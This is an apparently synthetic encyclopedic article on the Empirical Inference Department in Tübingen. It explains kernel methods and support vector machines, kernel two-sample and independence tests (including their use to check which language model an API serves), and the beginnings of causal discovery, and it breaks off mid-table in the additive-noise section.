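# The Empirical Inference Department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems: from kernel methods to causal learning

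## The department since 2001 and its first method, the support vector machine

The Empirical Inference Department is a machine learning department of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. Bernhard Schölkopf has directed it from the start. It is known mainly for its work on kernel methods, which were among the leading machine learning techniques around 2000, and on causal inference, which it later helped bring into the field.

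The department calls its subject "empirical inference". *Empirical Inference* (2016), a report by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems for its scientific advisers, uses the term for any inference from empirical data. One kind is learning a rule from examples and applying it to new ones. Another is working out which variables cause which, in order to predict the effect of an intervention, meaning a change made from outside. Knowing that smokers have a disease more often is enough to help predict who has it, but one has to know that smoking causes the disease to promise people that quitting will help.

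Bernhard Schölkopf became a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen in 2001, after working at AT&T Bell Laboratories, Microsoft Research and the start-up Biowulf Technologies, according to the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Bernhard Schölkopf*. *Professor Dr Bernhard Schölkopf*, a profile by the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, dates the department's founding to 2002. Both dates can be right if he needed some months to set up his group. In 2011 the Max Planck Society opened the Institute for Intelligent Systems, with sites in Stuttgart and Tübingen and Schölkopf among its founding directors, and the department moved there, according to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Empirical Inference* page.

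By the time of the 2016 report, the department had four main application areas (computational imaging, robot learning, neuroscience and bioinformatics) and a growing interest in astronomy. It said that working on many kinds of data helps researchers study principles of inference, rather than inference for one domain. It also adapted methods from one kind of data to another. For example, department members had built a model of the blur that a shaking camera leaves in a photograph. A magnetic resonance scanner records an image frequency by frequency, so a patient who moves blurs different frequencies differently. The group adapted the camera work to that case and recovered images from scans that standard reconstruction would have left useless.

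Much of the recent work uses neural networks. In March 2025 a team including Maximilian Dax, Jakob Macke and Schölkopf presented a network that analyses the gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars in about a second. This speed helps astronomers look for the light that follows the collision, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *News & Awards* page. Language models have also become a large subject. Twelve of the thirty works from 2026 in the *Publications* list of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a sister institute that Schölkopf also directs, have titles that mention language models. Others deal with causal effects, muscle-actuated robots and protein design.

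The department probably had around forty people shortly before 2025, but that figure is only a guess for 2026. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' staff page, *Empirical Inference*, has 41 entries, more than half of them doctoral students. The page is undated but seems to be from before April 2025, because it lists Zhijing Jin as a doctoral student and the institute was calling Jin a postdoc by then. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Empirical Inference* page names only twelve people and leaves out Schölkopf himself, so it cannot be the whole staff.

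Schölkopf still headed the department in November 2026, when the Südwest Presse's *Tübinger Informatiker ausgezeichnet* reported his election to the order Pour le mérite. In February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly elected him to its new scientific panel on AI, whose forty members assess the technology's risks and opportunities each year, according to the institute's *Bernhard Schölkopf elected for UN AI Scientific Panel*.

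### Learning a rule from examples

The department began with classification. The task is to learn from n examples a function f that labels new inputs correctly. Each example is an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, such as an image of a digit and whether it is a 7. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when this can succeed, usually assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example, past or future, comes independently from the same probability distribution P.

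The goal of learning is a function f with a low expected error R(f), the probability that f mislabels a new example from P. R(f) cannot be computed because P is unknown, but the training error, the share of the n examples that f mislabels, can be. If f is fixed in advance, the training error converges to R(f) as n grows, by the law of large numbers. This argument fails when a learning algorithm chooses f because it fits the examples. For example, a function that stores the training set, returns the stored label for any input it contains and returns −1 for every other input has zero training error but has learned nothing about new inputs.

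The remedy is to restrict the functions among which the algorithm may choose. If the class contains M functions, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of them satisfies

R(f) ≤ training error of f + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

With 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.022, so a training error of 3 per cent guarantees an expected error of at most about 5.2 per cent. If M grows to 2ⁿ, the number of ways to label n points, the term stays above 0.58 however many examples there are, so the guarantee is worse than the 50 per cent error expected from tossing a coin. Infinite classes need a subtler measure than M. The best known is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A richer class can still fit more data only at the expense of a weaker guarantee.

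All of this depends on P staying the same. If a classifier is trained on digits written by bank clerks and then used on digits written by schoolchildren, the training data and the cases it has to label come from different distributions. This is called distribution shift, and the inequality gives no guarantee under it, however large n is. The department later treated distribution shift as a causal problem.

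### Kernels and the widest margin

The simplest boundary between two classes is a straight line or, in more dimensions, a hyperplane, but this is too simple for many problems. Kernel methods keep the flat boundary and apply it after mapping the data into another space, called a feature space. *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) defines a kernel as a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩ of their images under some map Φ into the feature space. Any algorithm that needs only inner products can use k instead of computing Φ, which helps because the feature space may have infinitely many dimensions.

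A similarity score k can serve as a kernel only if the sum ΣᵢΣⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative, for any finite set of inputs xᵢ and any real numbers cᵢ. Each kernel has its own feature space, a space of functions called the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). In this space, the input x is represented by the function k(·, x), and the inner product of any function f with k(·, x) is f(x). With a suitable kernel, the inputs can be strings or graphs as well as vectors.

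Hofmann and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple classifier that averages the positive and negative examples separately in feature space, then assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. (The department later used the distance between two such averages to test whether two samples differ.) A support vector machine, or SVM, also draws a hyperplane in feature space but chooses it by a different criterion.

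The user first picks a kernel. Common choices are the plain inner product x·x′, a power of it such as (x·x′)², and the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), under which similarity decreases with distance at a rate set by σ. Chapelle and Schölkopf (2002), in *Incorporating Invariances in Non-Linear Support Vector Machines*, point out that choosing a kernel amounts to choosing a representation of the data, so the choice should reflect what the user already knows about the problem.

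The SVM labels x by the sign of ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ + b, where the vector w and the number b define a hyperplane. Often many hyperplanes separate the training examples, and the SVM chooses the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest examples on either side. If w and b are scaled so that those examples score exactly +1 and −1, the margin is 1/‖w‖, so the shortest w gives the widest margin.

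Real classes overlap, and one mislabelled example could ruin a strict separation. So the SVM lets each example fall short of the margin by an amount ξᵢ ≥ 0 and charges for it:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ.

A large C makes errors expensive and narrows the margin; a small C tolerates errors for the sake of a wide one.

The user must still choose C and the kernel's own parameters, such as σ. Training error can't guide this choice, because a tiny σ makes the Gaussian SVM behave much like the memorising function above. The usual practice is to train on part of the data with several combinations of values, keep the combination that makes the fewest errors on the held-out part, and leave the final test set untouched until the end. In the blog post *MNIST error rates for SVM on projected data* (2013), a self-described theorist instead settled on one "reasonable"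 value of C and trained a classifier for each pair of digits, a common way to apply a two-class method to ten classes.

A wide margin helps with new data because it restricts the function class. Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1996), in *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines*, attributed the SVM's performance to the fact that it minimises a bound on the expected error. For points inside a ball of radius r, hyperplanes that keep a distance of at least γ from every point can label at most about r²/γ² points in all possible ways, whatever the dimension of the space. This restriction matters most for the Gaussian kernel, whose feature space contains a function to fit any labels on any set of distinct points. Only the penalty on ‖w‖ keeps the SVM from choosing the more erratic of these functions. Such bounds are usually too loose to predict an actual error rate, so the held-out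 data are still necessary.

### The solution as a sum of kernel values

Solvers usually work on an equivalent problem with one weight αᵢ for each example. They maximise

Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ ΣᵢΣⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

The map Φ has dropped out and only kernel values remain. The problem is also convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the best one, a comfort that neural networks did not offer. The finished classifier is

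f(x) = sign(Σᵢ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b).

A support vector machine classifies a new input by comparing it with the training examples. Each example counts toward its own label in proportion to its weight and its similarity to the input. Examples well outside the margin get weight zero. The rest are the support vectors, and training on them alone would produce the same classifier.

This form is no accident of the SVM. The representer theorem, which George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba proved in an early version in 1971 and Schölkopf, Ralf Herbrich and Alexander Smola generalised in 2001, covers any method that minimises a loss on the training examples plus a penalty that increases with the norm of f in the RKHS. Every minimiser is a weighted sum of the functions k(·, xᵢ), one for each training example. The proof is short. Split f into a part built from those n functions and a part at right angles to all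 of them. Since f(xᵢ) is the inner product of f with k(·, xᵢ), the second part changes no value on the training set. It only adds to the norm, so the minimiser has none of it. A search through a space of possibly infinite dimension thus shrinks to a search for n numbers. (The SVM's constant b sits outside the penalty and needs a slight extension of the theorem.)

No straight line can separate the positive points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from the negative points (1, −1) and (−1, 1), a pattern known as XOR, or "exclusive or". The origin lies halfway between the two positive points and also halfway between the two negative points. A linear function that is positive at both positive points is therefore positive at the origin, and one that is negative at both negative points is negative there, so no linear function can do both.

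Now take the kernel (x·x′)². Two points of the same class have kernel value 4, and two points of opposite classes have kernel value 0. If all four weights equal a, the quantity to maximise is 4a − 16a², which peaks at a = 1/8 (C must be at least that large). By symmetry b is 0. Writing x₁ and x₂ for the two coordinates of a new point x, the sum inside the sign is

⅛[2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)²] = x₁x₂.

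This is +1 at both positive points and −1 at both negative ones, because the kernel's feature map sends x to (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²). Both positive points land on (1, √2, 1) and both negative points on (1, −√2, 1), so a plane can separate them.

The example also shows how much the choice of kernel determines before training. This kernel happens to include the product x₁x₂, the feature XOR requires. It also gives x and −x the same image, so if (1, 1) had been labelled positive and (−1, −1) negative, no amount of data and no value of C would have made it possible to separate them.

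### How deep networks overtook kernel machines

Schölkopf and Smola (2002) gathered this material into a 644-page textbook, *Learning with Kernels*. They presented kernel machines as a modular system, with a kernel chosen to suit the data and a base algorithm chosen to suit the task. According to the abstract, kernel machines were taking over from neural networks in several areas, among them bioinformatics and engineering. This reads like a publisher's blurb, but the claim was not absurd in 2002.

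The best evidence came from handwriting recognition. MNIST, then the standard benchmark, has 60,000 training images of digits and 10,000 test images. In *Training invariant support vector machines*, DeCoste and Schölkopf (2002) reported the lowest test error published on it up to that time. Yann LeCun's *MNIST handwritten digit database* lists their best result as 0.56 per cent, or 56 wrong images, against 1.4 per cent for a plain SVM with a Gaussian kernel.

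Most of that gain came from the researchers' knowledge that a digit shifted by a pixel is still the same digit. Schölkopf and his co-authors had shown in 1996 how to put such knowledge into an SVM. They trained it once, made transformed copies of the support vectors, which determine the boundary, and trained it again on the support vectors and their copies. In LeCun's table, shifts of one pixel gave an error rate of 0.68 per cent and shifts of two pixels gave 0.56 per cent. The difference is twelve images, not much more than chance variation on a test set of this size. The drop from 1.4 per cent is far too large for chance, although the kernel and the preprocessing also changed.

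By 2003 a convolutional neural network, which scans an image with small learned filters, had beaten the record with an error rate of 0.4 per cent. The decisive win for such networks came in 2012 in the ImageNet competition, which had about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. AlexNet, a deep convolutional network, left the right category out of its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which relied on features designed by hand.

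One reason was the amount of computation required. For n training examples, the table of kernel values has n² entries, which is 3.6 billion for MNIST and about 1.4 trillion for ImageNet. Solvers can avoid storing the whole table, but training time still grows much faster than n. A neural network trains on small batches, so the time for each pass through the data grows only in proportion to n. Prediction with an SVM is also slow, because each new input must be compared with every support vector, and where classes overlap, the number of support vectors grows with the training set. Burges and Schölkopf were already working on faster prediction in the 1990s, yet *Handwritten Digit Classification* (2009) still described polynomial-kernel SVMs on raw pixels as accurate but impractical to run.

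The other reason was that a kernel fixes the features before training begins. The SVM learns only how to weigh them, while a deep network also learns the features, layer by layer, and its last layer is often just a linear classifier on top of them. Results on MNIST were an early sign of how much this mattered. LeCun lists a 2007 SVM that used features from a trainable extractor and had an error rate of 0.83 per cent without distorted training images, compared with 1.4 per cent for the plain Gaussian SVM. The 2009 work reached 0.79 per cent with hand-made features (histograms of the directions of strokes and edges in each part of the image) and a kernel that was fast to compute. People could guess which features would be useful for digits, but not for photographs of a thousand kinds of object.

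The second reason was probably more important. From 2007 on, researchers had approximations that reduced the computation needed for kernel training to roughly proportional to n, but kernel machines still did not regain the lead in image recognition. Deep networks also cast doubt on the theory used to justify SVMs. A large network can fit completely random labels, so its class of functions is about as rich as a class can be. Measuring what the class can fit therefore does not explain why the same network predicts well when the labels are real.

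The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's list has thirty titles from 2026, none of which contains the word "kernel". Kernels are still used mainly where data are scarce, or where the mathematics of the feature space is of interest in its own right. In Gaussian process regression, for example, the kernel specifies how strongly the values of an unknown function at two points should vary together, and each prediction comes with a measure of its uncertainty. The department's 2025 papers, listed in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Publications*, include one from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning on making Gaussian processes work for larger datasets. Kernels can also represent a whole probability distribution as one point in feature space. A group at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, uses such representations to design predictors that withstand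 distribution shift.

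## Testing whether two samples differ or two variables are related

Two laboratories that measure gene activity in the same kind of tissue can pool their data only if both datasets follow the same distribution. Otherwise a pattern in the pooled data may reflect only a difference in procedure. Comparing averages can miss a difference between distributions, because distributions with the same mean may differ in spread or shape. In the 2000s Arthur Gretton, Schölkopf and others in the department developed a test that compares whole distributions. They published a first version in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2007) and a full account in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012).

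### A whole distribution as one point

The mean embedding of a distribution P is the average of k(·, X), the point that represents an input X in feature space, when X follows P:

μ_P = E[k(·, X)].

For a sample, the mean embedding is the average of the functions k(·, xᵢ). Since the inner product of a function f in the feature space with k(·, x) is f(x), the inner product of f with μ_P, the embedding of a distribution P, is the expected value of f(X) when X is drawn from P. The embedding therefore determines the mean of every function in the feature space.

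The kernel determines how much information about P the embedding preserves. With k(x, x′) = xx′ on the real numbers, the embedding preserves only the mean. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) explain in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* that the polynomial kernel (⟨x, x′⟩ + 1)ᵈ preserves the moments up to order d. With d = 2, two distributions with the same mean and variance get the same embedding, even if their tails differ.

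A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different embeddings. The Gaussian kernel is an example. On a closed and bounded region, the functions in its feature space can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. If two distributions have the same embedding, every function in the feature space has the same expected value under both, and so does every continuous function, which is only possible if the distributions are identical. The embedding therefore loses no information about P, at least when P itself is known and not just a sample from it.

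The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the distance ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖ between two embeddings. It also equals the largest gap between the expected values of f under P and under Q, over all functions f with norm at most 1, which explains the name. Multiplying out the square leaves only kernel values. For samples x₁, …, xₘ and y₁, …, yₙ, the estimate is

MMD² = (1/m²) ΣᵢΣⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) ΣᵢΣⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) ΣᵢΣⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

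The first two terms are the average similarities within each sample, and the third is twice the average similarity between the two samples. This version includes each point's similarity to itself, which makes the estimate too high on average. Leaving out these self-pairs removes the bias, but the estimate can then be negative.

### Shuffling the labels

Two samples from the same distribution still differ by chance, so a positive MMD does not by itself show that P and Q differ. The user first chooses a kernel, a bandwidth σ and a level, which is the accepted risk of declaring a difference where none exists, often 5 per cent. The user then computes the MMD, pools the two samples, and repeatedly splits the pool at random into groups of the original sizes, recomputing the MMD each time. If P and Q are the same, every such split is equally likely. The p-value is the share of splits, including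 the original, whose MMD is at least as large as the original's. If the p-value is no higher than the level, the user rejects the hypothesis that P and Q are equal. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the chosen level at any sample size.

Take X = {0, 1} and Y = {2, 3} with the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2). Points at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 have similarities of 1, 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. The average similarity within each sample is 0.803 and the average between them is 0.222, so

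MMD² = 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222 ≈ 1.16.

The other two ways to split the four points into pairs give smaller values, 0.567 for {0, 3} against {1, 2} and 0.220 for {0, 2} against {1, 3}. The real split therefore gives the largest value, but its p-value is 1/3 because there are only three splits. The smallest possible p-value is 1/10 with three points in each sample, and it first drops below 5 per cent with four, when it is 1/35.

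The samples in the 2012 paper were large enough for a fair trial of the test. Gretton and colleagues compared gene activity in healthy and tumour tissue, with 25 cases in each sample and 12,600 measurements per case. With a threshold found by resampling the pooled data, their test missed the difference in 1 per cent of 1,000 repetitions and gave a false positive in 4.5 per cent. The t-test, which compares only means, missed the difference every time. The closest competitor, which links neighbouring points into a tree and counts the links between the samples, missed it in 2.8 per cent. On one set of brain recordings, this tree-based test did better, missing the difference in 0.8 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for Gretton's test.

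No test is guaranteed to detect every difference between two distributions at a fixed sample size. If Q is the uniform distribution over m² points drawn from a distribution P, a sample of m points from Q has a better than 60 per cent chance of containing no repeats, in which case it looks exactly like a sample from P. Any guarantee of power, the probability of detecting a real difference, therefore requires an assumption about the kind of difference.

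### Bandwidth, dimension and cost

The bandwidth σ is one such assumption. Each point is similar only to itself if σ is tiny, and all points are equally similar if it is huge. In both cases, every split has nearly the same MMD and the test has almost no power. Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled data, which they called a heuristic. Shuffling does not change this median, so the false-alarm rate stays correct. But the median reflects the overall spread of the data, so the test may miss a difference that lies only in fine detail.

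Hagrass and Sriperumbudur (2026), in *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing*, explain why a fixed bandwidth can make fine differences hard to detect. The squared MMD is a weighted sum of squared differences at coarse and fine scales. The weights shrink as the scale gets finer, so even a large difference at a fine scale can add little to the sum. One remedy is to shrink the bandwidth as the sample grows. Another is spectral regularisation, which divides out most of the unequal weighting. Spectral regularisation can be enough for some kernels, such as the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), but their analysis of the Gaussian kernel needs a shrinking bandwidth as well. Since the right settings depend on the unknown difference, they combine tests over a grid of settings, which reduces sensitivity very slightly.

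The user can also learn the kernels from data. *DUAL* (2025) optimises a varied set of kernels, whereas two established methods, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, combine the kernels they start with. In the paper's experiments, DUAL kept relatively high and stable power even when the starting kernels were random. Such tuning uses the labels, so it has to be done on separate data or repeated for every shuffle. Otherwise the kernels are tuned to the real split but not to the shuffled ones, which biases the comparison.

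Differences are harder to detect in high dimensions. If s measures how smooth the difference between the two densities is and d is the number of dimensions, the smallest squared difference that any test can reliably detect with N points decreases in proportion to N^(−4s/(4s+d)). For s = 1, halving it takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension, 11 times as much in ten dimensions and 67 million times as much in a hundred. In the 2012 experiments, the test could nevertheless tell apart two Gaussians of different variance in up to 2,500 dimensions with 250 points per sample, because their variances differed in every coordinate and each new dimension therefore added evidence. A difference confined to a few coordinates would have been much harder to find.

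Cost is the third difficulty, since the number of kernel values grows with the square of the sample size. Gretton and colleagues also offered a version that uses each point only once. It takes two points from each sample, computes

k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁),

moves on to the next four points and averages the results. The estimate is noisier, but the time grows only in proportion to the sample size and the data need not stay in memory. On three of four datasets this version reached a given error rate with less computation, though with far more data. On one of them, a set of census records, it still missed some differences at the largest sample size. The full test is therefore better when data are scarce, and the fast one when they are plentiful. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) addresses a related cost, with a nearly linear-time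 computation of the variance of the MMD.

### Which language model is behind an API?

A recent use of the test shows how much a suitable kernel can help in high dimensions. Many people use language models through an API, which connects them to a model on a company's computers. The company may store the model's weights at lower precision to save money, or train the model further, without telling its customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such changes as a two-sample problem. The user sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and tests whether the answers come from the same distribution.

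Their kernel is zero for answers to different prompts. For answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of one). This kernel is not characteristic, so it cannot detect some differences. A kernel that equals 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise would lose no information, but a small sample of long answers may contain no two alike, so every comparison would give 0. With 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and 50 tokens per answer, the token-matching kernel had a median power of 77.4 per cent for detecting lowered precision and watermarking, a hidden statistical mark in the text. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, the mildest reduction in precision they tried.

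In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one company's version of one of four Llama models from Meta. They counted an endpoint as deviating only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit original. Eleven endpoints deviated, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this in the paper and state that they shared nothing with the companies before publication.

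A failed test does not show that the API's answers are worse. On programming problems, the MMD between two endpoints was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. One service's supposed GPT-5 gave detectably different answers from the official model on mathematics and science questions. A pass does not prove that the model is genuine either. According to the study, it covers only the answers tested. A company could serve the real model for those prompts and a cheaper one for others.

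### From comparing samples to measuring dependence

Two variables X and Y are independent if their joint distribution equals the product of their separate distributions, called marginals. Independence is therefore a question about whether two distributions are equal, and MMD can answer it. Take a kernel k for X and a kernel l for Y, and let the similarity of two pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′) be k(x, x′)l(y, y′). The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, is the squared MMD between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals:

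HSIC = E[k(X, X′)l(Y, Y′)] + E[k(X, X′)] E[l(Y, Y′)] − 2E[a(X)b(Y)].

Here (X′, Y′) is an independent copy of (X, Y), a(x) is the average similarity of x to a random X′, and b(y) is the same for y. In *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*, Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026) note that if both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent. With three or more variables, this guarantee needs a stronger condition on the kernels.

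For m observed pairs, let K and L be the tables of kernel values k(xᵢ, xⱼ) and l(yᵢ, yⱼ), and let H be the identity matrix minus a matrix with 1/m in every entry. Replacing the expectations with averages gives

HSIC = tr(KHLH)/m².

Multiplying by H on both sides centres a table, so that its rows and columns each sum to zero. The trace then multiplies the centred tables entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum is large when observations that are alike in x also tend to be alike in y. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) had introduced HSIC differently, as the size of a covariance between the two feature spaces. The main practical advantage of HSIC over earlier kernel measures was its simplicity, since it needs no regularisation parameter.

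Suppose x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y = x². The covariance is zero because the contributions of −1 and 1 cancel, although x determines y completely. With the same Gaussian kernel as before for both variables, HSIC is about 0.014, the sum of its three terms, 0.527, 0.522 and −1.035.

Whether an HSIC of 0.014 is large depends on the number of observations. *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2008) provided the missing test. One version keeps the x values fixed and repeatedly shuffles the y values, recomputing HSIC each time. With the three points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), no shuffle gives less than 0.014 and most give 0.041, so there is no evidence of dependence. With 100 copies of each point from independent draws, HSIC is still 0.014, but that is now far above the shuffled average of about 0.0002.

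In the 2008 paper, Gretton and colleagues used the English and French records of the Canadian parliament to test whether English paragraphs were related to the French ones paired with them. The pairs were either translations or random pairings from debates on the same topic, so that shared subject matter alone could not distinguish the translations. The kernels compared English only with English and French only with French, by counting shared strings of ten characters. With just ten pairs, the shuffling test detected the translations in all 300 repetitions on each of three topics, with a false-alarm rate between 5 and 9 per cent. With a kernel that compared word counts, it missed 9 to 20 per cent of the translations. A faster test, which replaces shuffling with a formula for the chance distribution, missed all of them with ten pairs, with either kernel. On numerical data the two versions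 had performed equally well, and the formula was about a hundred times faster.

Both shuffling tests assume that the observations are independent of one another. Two unrelated temperature records may both drift upwards for a week. Shuffling one of them destroys its drift, so the real HSIC looks exceptional by comparison. One remedy, which Gretton and colleagues mention from earlier work, is to keep only measurements far enough apart in time to be nearly independent, but this discards data. Another is to shift one whole record in time, which preserves its internal pattern but works only if that pattern stays stable over time.

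### Independence given a third variable

Among schoolchildren, shoe size and reading skill are related because both increase with age. It is often more useful to test whether two variables A and B are still related once a third variable C is known, and many methods for inferring causal structure depend on the result. If C has only a few values, such as school years, one can shuffle the values of A within each group. If C is continuous, each of its values may occur only once, so there may be no other observations in the group to shuffle with.

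This difficulty has no general solution. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that if a test keeps its false-alarm rate below 5 per cent for every continuous distribution in which A and B are independent given C, it detects any given dependence at most 5 per cent of the time. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example in which the thirtieth decimal digit of C is added to both A and B. The two are independent given C, but anyone who does not look at that digit will find them strongly related and C irrelevant.

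Real data rarely contain information in the thirtieth decimal place, so this does not explain why the tests fail so often in practice. The department introduced the main kernel test, KCI, in 2011. It predicts the features of A and of B from C, then checks whether the remainders left unexplained by the two predictions are related. If the predictions were perfect, a valid and powerful test would exist, as He and colleagues show. The failures come entirely from errors in the predictions. If both predictions are too low for seven-year-olds, both remainders will be too high at that age, and the test may report a relation between shoe size and reading skill that age fully explains.

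Another kernel on C determines how the test combines evidence from different ages. If A and B are positively related in young children and negatively in older ones, a simple average over all ages may be zero. A kernel that separates the ages can detect both relations, but it also makes the test more sensitive to regression errors at particular ages. He and colleagues found that choosing this kernel for power often increased false alarms. SplitKCI, a 2024 variant, reduces false alarms but, they report, is far from eliminating them. Large samples are also a problem because KCI's running time typically grows with the cube of the sample size, according to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026). Versions based on random features are faster, but the user has to choose the number of features as well as the kernel and its bandwidth.

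Researchers can get around the impossibility result if they already know exactly how A depends on C, for example because they assigned A by a lottery whose odds depended on C. They can then build a valid test without learning that relation from the data.

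## Telling cause from effect in observed data

HSIC can show that two variables are related, but not which of them influences the other. Dominik Janzing, who had studied physics and worked on quantum computing at the University of Karlsruhe, brought that question to the department. In 2003 he started a project on causal inference at Karlsruhe with a student, Xiaohai Sun. It grew into a joint project with the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, then the department's home. Janzing moved there in 2007 and founded a causal inference group with Schölkopf, according to his staff page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In 2017 Jonas Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf published a textbook, *Elements of Causal Inference*. It divides the field into causal reasoning, which uses a causal model to make predictions, and causal discovery, which infers the model from data, according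 to the same institute's *Causal Inference* page.

*Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) illustrates the reason for the turn to causal learning with a web shop that recommends a laptop to a customer looking for a laptop rucksack. In past sales data, the two purchases are equally informative about each other. But a recommendation is an intervention, and people buy the rucksack because they have the laptop, so recommending the laptop makes little sense.

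The department was also dissatisfied with the existing way of inferring causes from conditional independence, developed by Judea Pearl and others. In its 2016 report, the institute listed three weaknesses: several causal structures may imply the same independences, conditional independence is hard to test, and the approach usually ignores how complex the functions linking the variables are. The department's own methods for two variables make use of those functions.

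### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model computes each variable Xᵢ from its direct causes PAᵢ and a noise term Uᵢ:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ).

The noise terms stand for everything the model leaves out and are usually assumed to be independent of one another. The sign := marks an assignment, whose two sides, unlike those of an equation, cannot be swapped. An intervention replaces one assignment, for example with a constant, and leaves the others unchanged. X has a causal effect on Y if setting X to different values can change the distribution of Y.

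In a model of weather stations, altitude might depend only on noise, and temperature on altitude and noise. Moving a station uphill changes its temperature, but heating it does not change its altitude. Merely observing a high temperature, however, suggests that the station is low.

Researchers can also use the model to answer counterfactual questions, about what would have happened in an observed case if something had been different. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example Y := 3X + U. If X was 2 and Y was 6.5, then U must have been 0.5. Had X been 1 in that same case, Y would have been 3.5.

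### Why two variables are not enough

Countries with more storks have more births. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a third factor such as land area might increase both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that every dependence between two variables arises in one of these three ways. Selecting which cases are observed can also produce a dependence. A mechanic who sees only cars that won't start will find that flat batteries and broken starter motors are related, because a car with a good battery must have something else wrong with it.

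A third measured variable can sometimes show which of two related variables is the cause. Suppose A and B are independent but both are related to C. If there are no hidden causes and no effects that cancel exactly, C must be an effect of both. If instead A and B are related but become independent once C is known, C may cause both, A may affect B through C, or B may affect A through C. These three structures imply the same independences, so no test of independence can distinguish them.

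With only X and Y, there is no third variable to condition on. A structural causal model does not help either if its function is unrestricted. Let U be the rank of Y among all cases with the same X, as a fraction between 0 and 1. For continuous variables, U has the same uniform distribution at every X, so it is independent of X, and X and U together determine Y. That gives a valid model in which X causes Y. Swapping X and Y gives a model in which Y causes X, and it fits the data just as well.

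### Additive noise

In 2009 Patrik Hoyer, Janzing, Schölkopf and others proposed a restriction that breaks this symmetry. They assumed that the effect Y is a function of the cause X plus noise N that is independent of X, so Y = f(X) + N. The cause can then shift the distribution of the effect but not change its shape. If a model of this form holds from X to Y, usually none holds from Y to X.

The method predicts Y from X with a flexible regression, subtracts the predictions from the observed values, and uses HSIC to test whether these residuals are independent of X. It then repeats these steps with X and Y swapped. If the residuals pass the test in only one direction, the method chooses that direction. If both directions pass, the data do not distinguish between them. If neither passes, the additive noise assumption is probably wrong for this pair. In both cases the method should not choose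 a direction.

Suppose X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and Y = X + N, where N is +½ or −½ with equal probability. The best prediction of Y is X itself, and the residual is ±½ at every X, so the forward direction passes. In the other direction, the six equally likely pairs give this:

| Y | Possible X | Best prediction of X | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| −½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | 0 or 1 | ½ | ±½ |
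| 1½ | 1 or 2 | 1½ | ±½ |
| 2½ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

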